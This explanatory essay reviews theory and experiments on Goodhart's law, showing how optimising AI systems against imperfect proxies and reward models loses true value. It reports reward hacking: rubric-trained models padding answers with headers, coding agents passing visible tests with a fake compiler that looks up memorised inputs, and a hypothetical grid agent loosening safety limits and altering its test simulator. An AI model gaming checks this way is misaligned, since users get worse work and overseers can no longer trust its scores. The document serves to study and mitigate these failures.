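In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. People value both trains going straight at 0.9, the two states in which one train turns unnecessarily at 0.7 and 0.4, and the state in which both turn and crash at 0. The AI assigns the same values to the first three states but values the crash at 1, so it is right about three of the four states. If the AI is a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with all four states equally likely, the chance of a crash rises with optimisation strength, k, from 25 per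 cent at k = 0 to 31 per cent at k = 1 and 70 per cent at k = 10. By k = 100, a crash is almost certain.

A catastrophic U needs more errors when some states are perfect. If people valued the straight route at 1, giving the crash a score of 1 would only produce a tie, so U would also have to undervalue the straight route. In general, when V takes at least three different values, a catastrophic U has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one more. If 100 of the 1,024 settings of ten switches were perfect, it would have to be wrong about at least 101 settings, nearly 10 per cent of the total. If none were perfect, one error would be enough. People who would be fully satisfied with many outcomes are therefore safer from complete catastrophe, though a U with fewer errors may still lead some optimisers to a bad state.

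In the continuous version, a state is a point with n coordinates between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. V and U are continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the probability of U and V differing by more than a tolerance α at a randomly sampled state is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every V, and for every α and β above zero, however small, a catastrophic U exists.

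The proof builds such a U by first trimming the extremes of V by less than α, so that the result never quite reaches 0 or 1. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, and another that drops to 0 somewhere else so that U still covers the full range. U and V disagree by a large amount only inside the spikes, so making the spikes narrow enough brings the chance of sampling a large disagreement below β. A powerful optimiser still ends up at the top of the upward spike, which is the worst state.

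### Every attribute included, at the wrong rate

The errors in those two versions are arbitrary. In the third, Cross and colleagues require U to rise with every attribute people care about. U can be wrong only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. They call such a U a *tradeoff proxy*.

A tradeoff proxy increases whenever one attribute improves and none gets worse. Optimising it therefore leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which raising one attribute requires lowering another. But for any point on the frontier, however lopsided, some tradeoff proxy ranks it above every other feasible state. So if the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

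Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves the most meals and its customers get no satisfaction. A proxy can always count higher satisfaction as an improvement and still rank this point first, because it gives too much weight to an extra meal. The straight-line proxy for food and heating fails in the same way.

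If one attribute can replace another at a fixed rate, wrong weights do limited damage. Cross and colleagues mention the case where V is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. With a budget of a + b = 1, the best split is worth 2, but maximising the proxy gives a split worth 1, so half the value is lost. The loss would be larger if the weights differed more.

The theorem also shows how to limit the loss without correcting the proxy. Suppose a rule requires the household to spend at least 0.1 on food and at least 0.1 on heating. The worst point left on the frontier is then worth √0.09 = 0.3, so every proxy that rises with both attributes keeps at least 60 per cent of the attainable value. A proxy that omits heating also keeps 60 per cent. Whoever sets the minimums must know what the attributes are, but doesn't need the right weights.

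Total catastrophe is harder to produce with a tradeoff proxy. It can happen only if the worst feasible state by people's standards is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other feasible state. Cross and colleagues call a set of feasible states like this possible but "not terribly natural". They say the same of sets in which no tradeoff proxy does any damage. For example, if a restaurant could serve the most meals and fully satisfy its customers at the same time, its frontier would be a single point.

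### Would training produce such proxies?

Cross and colleagues prove that ruinous proxies exist but do not show that training is likely to produce one. They describe the proxy with the spikes as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that meet a strict standard to agree well with human values. Calculating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible U. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function, and the choice of language can make a given function's probability arbitrarily large or small.

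The spikes are unnatural partly because they sit exactly on the worst state. A less contrived error would overrate a random state, but that could also be ruinous if most states are nearly worthless. Carlsmith thinks most people would say this of random arrangements of matter. The spikes' narrowness is a weaker reason to think them unnatural. In a world with ten coordinates, two spikes that each extend a quarter of the way across would together fill only about five millionths of the space. A test on randomly chosen states would almost always miss them, even though neither is narrow in any one direction.

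A preference for simple functions should make spikes less likely, since a copy of V with one exception for train crashes is more complicated than V itself. But it doesn't protect against corners, because 0.51x + 0.49y is at least as simple as √(xy), and x alone is simpler still. A programmer might well choose the weighted sum or x alone, and a learning system trained only on fairly even splits would have little evidence against the weighted sum. The case for expecting large losses in practice therefore depends much more on missing attributes and missing diminishing returns than on spikes.

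All of Cross and colleagues' results also concern unlimited optimisation, and they don't establish how much optimisation power is too much. In the railway example, the bad proxy does little harm at k = 1, where the expected value of V is 0.49, compared with 0.50 before any optimisation. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilisers.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which virtually any fixed goal that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They count a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The lower baseline is the value an agent achieves by expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal, and the higher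 is the value of acting with no knowledge of the world or of people's wishes. They compare the higher baseline to an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. An agent could therefore lose most of the attainable value without causing a catastrophe in their sense, provided it did better than the fallen robot.

The result depends on these conditions, which are assumptions about the world. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes. For example, in the household that starts with 0.2 on food, a program that maximised food but could move only 0.3 of the budget would stop at the best possible split.

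## How do rare large errors and limited information turn a good proxy into a bad one?

The 2ε bound applies only if the proxy is close to the true value at every outcome the optimiser can reach. Testing a proxy usually establishes something weaker, such as that its errors are small on average. The effect of optimising the proxy then depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a program scores a large random collection of meal plans and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Each score is U = V + X, where V is the plan's true value and X is the error.

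If V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution, strong selection does fairly well. Measured from the average plan, a plan with score u has an expected true value of

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var stands for variance. If the error varies as much as the true value does, this is half the score. In units of V's standard deviation, the best score among a million plans is about 6.9 and the plan that earns it is worth about 3.4 on average, while the best plan in the collection is worth about 4.9. The program therefore achieves 71 per cent of the possible improvement, even though half the variation in its scores is noise. It would lose more than half only if the error had more than three times the variance of V.

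### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are more common when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The usual example is a power law, where that chance falls like 1/x² or 1/x³.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates the effect of selection for several combinations of true value and error. The example below has the same form as two of its cases. V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of V and always positive. In the light-tailed column, the chance of an error above x is e^(−60x). In the heavy-tailed column, it is (0.01/x)^2.5 for any x above 0.01. In both columns, the error averages about 0.017 and the correlation between U and V across the whole collection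 is above 0.998.

| Share of plans selected | Average V, light-tailed error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 150 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 4,900 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 1 in 230,000 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 36 million | 0.98 | 0.52 |

With the light-tailed error, selection stops helping after a point but does no harm. With the heavy-tailed error, the selected plans are barely better than plans picked at random, which average 0.5. The strictest selection in the heavy-tailed column corresponds to a score of about 11. To reach that score, a perfect plan needs an error above 10 and a worthless plan needs one above 11. Under the power law, the larger error is only 21 per cent less likely than the smaller one, so a perfect plan has hardly any advantage. Under the exponential, the larger error is about 10²⁶ times less likely.

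El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for errors of this kind. If the overall correlation between score and true value is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, the limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only rough. In the table's heavy-tailed example, it gives a limit of about 5 per cent, but the average true value starts to fall at around the top 1 per cent.

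The true value can have a heavy tail too, as when a few plans are far better than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if its tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, so strict selection works very well. If the error's tail is much heavier, selection eventually does harm, but it may not do so until it is extremely strict. In one of their simulations, the harm appeared only when selection was narrowed to about the top one in four million.

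If the error is independent of the true value and has the heavier tail, extreme selection will at worst return the program to the average of the collection in the long run. Whether this is a catastrophic loss depends on the collection. A random menu from a cookbook is still decent, but most people would place almost no value on a random arrangement of matter.

### When the worst outcomes have the largest errors

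Selection can do much worse than a random choice when the error's distribution depends on the true value, V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which V has no lower limit, although very bad outcomes are exponentially rare. The error has zero mean and the same small variance at every level of V, but its tail is heavier for worse outcomes. As selection becomes stricter, more of the top-scoring outcomes are terrible ones with enormous errors, and the expected true value of the selected outcomes falls without limit. A tester who measured the mean and variance of the error separately for good, mediocre and terrible outcomes would find no difference.

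El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system. A user has a fixed underlying taste, but past recommendations gradually shift what the user says they want. The designers' score underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the score and the user's true satisfaction was 0.8. The best version achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539, while the version with the highest score achieved 986, less than 2 per cent of that. They do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems. Their formula for satisfaction also makes extreme results likely, because one almost perfect recommendation can add up to 100,000 points, far more than hundreds of fairly good ones.

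When the error depends on the true value, a lighter tail can do more damage than a heavier one. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a case in which V is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly where V is close to zero. Selecting for high scores then drives V towards zero. If the selected scores are at least 100 times the smallest possible error, the average V among them is about one ten-thousandth when the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x², and about one hundred-millionth when it falls like 1/x⁴. With the lighter tail, an error that large is plausible only if V is even closer to zero.

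Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a case they call *benign* Goodhart. If V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but their expected true value keeps rising without limit. This holds even if V and X are correlated. A vanishing correlation among the top scorers therefore doesn't show that further selection is useless, let alone harmful.

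### Keeping a model close to its starting point

Developers of language models often rely on a learned proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. To keep the language model among answers where the reward model is fairly accurate, they usually penalise it for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

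D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) is the new model's. The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. For any proxy score and any divergence above zero, some model exceeds that score while staying within that divergence, by very occasionally giving answers that the proxy enormously overrates.

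Suppose that under the starting model, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then have a chance of one in a billion. Raising this chance to 1 per cent adds about 15 points to the average score, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats from the starting model. Raising the chance of errors above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. With a light-tailed error whose chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), adding 15 points to the average error would require a divergence of at least 12 nats.

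In the second version, the model answers exactly as before 99.999 per cent of the time, so its average true value hardly changes if true value is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when optimisation achieves a very high score but no more true value than the starting model had. This criterion differs from losing more than half the attainable value, though both can apply to the same model.

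Their theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. If developers subtract a fixed multiple of the divergence from the score, Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, perhaps along with the true value. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence. Once scores are high, a model at the cap gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

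If the error is light-tailed and independent of a true value that has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true value arbitrarily high. To find out which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings that the reward model overrated. If a language model produced the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time, it would gain less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of 13 nats. This suggests the reward model's errors are light-tailed, although a better search might find larger ones.

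Even when errors are light-tailed, selecting for high scores can fail if the error depends on the true value, V, as it probably does in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The score is unbiased at every level of V, and no tail is heavy. But as selection becomes stricter, nearly all the top scorers have a V between −1 and 1, because a mediocre answer with a large positive error is far more common than an excellent answer. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why experiments have found trained models getting worse as they optimise reward models, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested appear light-tailed.

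A developer could also remove a heavy tail by clipping scores, which means limiting them to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues point out that this creates a new error when large differences matter. For example, a share-trading agent with a clipped reward has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping also allows extremely large errors if the true value can be extremely negative, because a disaster could still receive the maximum score.

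Maier and colleagues conclude that developers cannot know in advance when optimisation will become harmful, because nobody can write down the true value of a general-purpose AI's behaviour and therefore measure the tail of the proxy's error. They regard harmful over-optimisation as a plausible default and call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Their argument about measurement is convincing, at least for goals as vague as satisfying human preferences. But being unable to measure the tail is not evidence that it is heavy, so their case for treating harm as the default depends on a further claim, that errors can grow along the many dimensions a proxy leaves out. That claim is plausible, but they don't quantify it.

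### How many bits a safe goal needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable AI about what people want before it could safely pursue the resulting goal. In their setup, the designer fixes the goal before the AI learns about the world.

The safety threshold, below which they call a result catastrophic, lies between their two baselines. The higher baseline, *contemporary value*, is the value of acting without any information, as the untrained robot does. The lower one, *primordial value*, is the value of expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal. In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software that runs an energy grid. Contemporary value is then the value of the grid as people run it today, since an AI that does nothing leaves it unchanged. Most outages are protective shutdowns. If the AI's goal is to reduce outages and pass tests in a simulator, a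 capable AI loosens the safety limits that trigger these shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

Their main theorem says that a goal which avoids catastrophe must contain at least

(1/p) × [ s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b)) ]

bits of information about what people want. Here s is the safety threshold and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1. The remaining term, p, is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the ways the world might turn out to be.

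A simplified version shows why p matters so much. Suppose each possible outcome is randomly assigned one of a million labels, only outcomes with one label turn out to be attainable, and the designer does not know which label that is. A goal that ranks a safe outcome first overall is of little use, because that outcome is almost certainly unattainable. The goal needs to rank a safe outcome first within each label, or within enough labels to reach the threshold. If knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of any other, the designer has to supply the information for each label separately.

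With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline b of 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the goal must contain at least 2.3 million bits, which is just under 300 kilobytes, or about the length of a short novel. If it is one in a trillion, the goal must contain at least 290 gigabytes. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying only on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them in the first case and 2.3 trillion in the second. A goal that exceeds these minimums can still be unsafe.

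The conclusion that a safe goal is impractical therefore depends heavily on attainability, which the theorem does not quantify. For the software agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest the designer might have to cover "perhaps millions or billions" of outcomes. If attainability is one in a billion, the example above needs about 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Their own estimate is millions or billions of terabytes, because they suppose that specifying a single outcome, meaning everything the agent will ever observe, might take terabytes.

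But the bound measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe one fully. Lowering b from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the figure in square brackets only from 2.33 to about 9 bits. That figure would reach a terabyte only if b were about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). Such a small b is conceivable, since a terabyte of random data almost never describes a working energy grid, but Marklund and colleagues do not estimate b.

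The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so nobody can learn anything about one outcome's value from another's. This is false for meal plans, where swapping Tuesday's dinner with Wednesday's changes almost nothing. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in the group.

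They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes are usually attainable in the same circumstances. If the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, p stays the same. At the other extreme, suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one 63 per cent of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Reality is presumably somewhere in between. A household that cannot buy salmon can often buy trout, but a power cut rules out every hot meal at once. Unless we know roughly how attainability varies among similar outcomes, we cannot tell from the theorem whether a safe goal needs a few bits or many gigabytes.

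The goal has to cover every possibility partly because it is fixed in advance. In the version with a million labels, a designer who could wait to see which label was attainable would have to identify safe outcomes in only one group. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest letting the AI ask people questions and update its goal as it learns about the world, though they leave the question of when this works to future research.

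### Optimising less

Their other remedy is to limit the optimiser. The agent starts with the policies that do best without any information and reweights them by their expected proxy scores, as the Boltzmann optimiser does, with λ as the optimisation pressure. By a result they call "Goldilocks' law", if the starting policies are not all equally good, some proxy and some positive pressure do better than the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply.

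Weak optimisation pressure works because, when λ is close to zero, increasing it raises the true value at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true value among the starting policies. The proxy therefore only has to be better than chance at comparing harmless policies, whereas under strong pressure it has to be accurate for extreme ones. However, the law guarantees only some improvement, possibly tiny, over a baseline such as a robot lying on the floor, and it doesn't show how to find the right λ. It also assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, which rules out the unlimited scores in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

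Quantilisers limit the optimiser without depending on the tail of the error. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed them in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A q-quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, so it makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. The expected harm from any side effect, including one that nobody thought of, is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution.

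Suppose a person planning meals has a one in a million chance of choosing a plan that poisons someone. A 0.1-quantiliser has at most a one in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan, and a 0.01-quantiliser has at most a one in 10,000 chance. At q = 0.000001 the bound reaches 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. Taylor proves that quantilising gives the highest expected score of any method with the same guarantee on harm.

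This limit restricts extreme answers more tightly than a KL penalty does, which matters when errors are heavy-tailed. The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when an answer becomes far more likely, as long as that answer remains rare. In the example above, the model made its most extreme answers ten trillion times more likely with almost no KL penalty, whereas a 0.01-quantiliser could make them at most 100 times more likely. In the table's heavy-tailed example, a 0.01-quantiliser would choose a plan worth about 0.99 on average, close to the best possible result.

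The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution, and it weakens over repeated choices. A 0.1-quantiliser that makes six choices can make a particular sequence of actions a million times more likely than it would be under the trusted distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. An agent that looks for a good enough plan might decide to build a maximiser, since a maximiser would certainly find one. A quantiliser is unlikely to do this if building a maximiser is very improbable under the trusted distribution.

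The cap of 1/q applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If people have a one in a billion chance of finding a cure for a disease, a 0.01-quantiliser has at most a one in ten million chance, even if its score identifies the cure perfectly. The cap also limits ordinary improvements. Suppose the true values of a million meal plans follow a normal distribution and the score has no error. A random choice from the top hundredth achieves on average 55 per cent of the improvement the best plan would bring, and one from the top tenth achieves 36 per cent. If the average plan is worth nothing, the 0.1-quantiliser loses more than half of the attainable value, which is a catastrophic loss by the definition used here, even though its target is exactly right.

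## Do trained AI systems get worse when a proxy is pushed too hard?

The harm from optimising hard against a learned proxy depends on the proxy's errors, which cannot be worked out from theory alone, so researchers have measured it. They optimise a language model against a proxy, grade its answers at intervals with a better measure, and check whether the two scores diverge. Human judgement is the obvious better measure, but plotting even one curve of scores during optimisation requires a great many judgements.

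In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which compared pairs of answers. They used its labels for 90,000 pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, or by reinforcement learning, which uses the proxy's scores to update the model itself.

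They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

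The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so it is flat near the peak and small errors there do little harm. Going 10 per cent past the peak distance loses 1 per cent of the gain, and the whole gain is gone only at twice the peak distance. Distance also grows very slowly with n. If the peak comes at 1,000 samples, the formula implies that half the gain remains at about 80 million samples, and some of it remains until about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning leaves less room for overshoot. Its curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, but without a penalty the distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaks at step 1,000 could lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. These figures are extrapolations from the formulas, and zero means the starting model's score, which is some way above worthless.

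Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal error, as when a proxy learns that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. A larger proxy has a smaller β, so its peak comes later and is higher. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold model is itself a stand-in for people. Their experiment measures the difference between the proxy and the gold model, but not the difference between the gold model and what people want. Human labellers sometimes reward the appearance of success, as when a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Losses of this kind would add to those the experiment measured.

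### How much data buys how much pressure

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave a better proxy, but no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

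where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit, and it may do harm.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose almost exactly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, although ln M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The 500-fold increase in data justifies only about 6 more nats of divergence. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The tests covered only selection and reweighting of existing answers, so the rule still needs checking on models changed by training.

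### Why the true reward turns down

The rise and fall in true quality also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure true quality. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), true quality under an imperfect proxy can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours.

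Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true reward falls as a proxy is optimised further. They used small decision problems, such as finding a way across a grid, where they could compute the true reward exactly. They blended pairs of random reward functions to make proxies at varying distances from the true one. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure counts every drop, however small, and depends on how they drew the proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail.

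Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a many-sided solid. A reward function is a direction in the same space. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face of the solid, then slides along the face. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. Sliding along the face still increases the proxy but can reduce the true reward.

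Suppose a meal plan has nutrition x and salt y, each between 0 and 1. The true value is x − 0.2y, but the programmer thinks salt is good and uses the proxy x + 0.2y. A planner that starts at (0, 0.5) and follows the proxy reaches maximum nutrition at (1, 0.7), and the true value rises from −0.1 to 0.86. Only more salt can now raise the proxy, so the planner adds salt until y = 1, and the true value falls to 0.8.

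The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, the optimiser should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. Here the angle is about 23 degrees, so the threshold is 39 per cent. Adding salt raises the score at 20 per cent of the steepest rate, so the planner stops at 0.86.

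The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It guards against the worst true reward that the angle allows, so if the household actually valued x + 0.1y, the rule would still stop the planner at the same point, although adding more salt would have helped. In four-fifths of the runs there was no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward. The guarantee also no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ.

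### Measurements on current language models

Developers now often train models on open-ended tasks with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a second language model checks answers against. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on questions from other benchmarks and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers too. The stronger judge's scores are the gold measure below.

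| Model and subject | Best gold score (%) | Average, steps 400–600 (%) | Share of best score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 10% |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 17% |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18% |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 25% |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 34% |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 32% |

The stronger judge's score for the 8B medical model peaked around step 240, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72 per cent. Answers from late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" on any question. The stronger judge may also be biased, but as Yang and colleagues argue, a constant bias would shift all its scores equally and would not make them fall during training.

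A better judge can remove much of this loss. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7B model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. With the weaker judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended. A panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected 65 per cent of the medical criteria that the weaker judge newly credited late in training, up from 39 per cent at the start. For the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

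But even the strong judge could check only what the rubric listed. When frontier models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the model's answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Improving the judge doesn't solve this omitted-attribute problem.

A proxy that performs better on a fixed test set isn't necessarily more robust. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models which reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model is optimised against them.

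The evidence is mixed on whether the size of the optimised model matters. The largest model lost the smallest share in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that wrongly credited criteria grew by about the same amount at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### How large the losses are

None of the average losses in the table is catastrophic, and in some experiments there was almost no fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxies from both families, with a KL penalty. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the final gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, but the gold score levelled off and never fell by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. They credit the penalty, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty works much like stopping early.

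The average stayed stable, but one attribute dropped sharply. The Llama-based proxy gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, so models trained against it learned to explain how to look something up instead of answering. In the worst case, a Llama model's accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 35 per cent to 2 per cent, a near-total loss for a user who mainly wants facts. Models trained against the Qwen-based proxy kept answering, but when asked about things that don't exist, they invented details at least 97 per cent of the time, up from 83 and 95 per cent before training.

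In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training cut a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on its main task by 43 percentage points, measured on 320 held-out examples, while its answers grew longer and used more citations and legal jargon. The model probably lost more than half its accuracy, because a 43-point drop is less than half only if it began above 86 per cent, and it scored just 50 per cent on a smaller test set early in training. This is weak evidence about near misses, however, because the correlation between the proxy and the true reward hovered around zero during training, so the proxy was never close to right.

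Coding agents show some of the largest gaps. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but tests that combined those features were hidden. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. On tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, the worst gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning the program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

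Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it is probably inability, since a program can pass the easy tests legitimately and still fail a hard one. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which is consistent with either explanation. The study also measures the gap at one point in time, so it does not show a decline from an earlier peak. Further search did not reliably close the gap, though, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

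### What would make the losses near-total

Marklund and colleagues argue that fixed goals lead very capable agents to catastrophe, but they concede that most recorded reward hacking is benign and that designers can typically fix it by changing the objective. The recent experiments mostly support this. Yang and colleagues reduced the 8B science model's fall from 21.5 to 16.4 points by ignoring a random half of the rubric at each step, so that no shortcut was rewarded every time. On a random sample of answers, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold score, minus a penalty for overrating. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones.

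Fresh feedback also helps, but not indefinitely. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updating a proxy that predicted only numerical scores restored its agreement with an expert model, but training over-optimised it again within 200 steps of each update. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments resisted over-optimisation better.

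All these remedies require someone to have a better measure than the proxy, or at least to notice that something has gone wrong. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks. If no available judge can assess the work, developers would see only the rising proxy score. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial substitute, which compares the probability the model assigns to its rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its context. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out.

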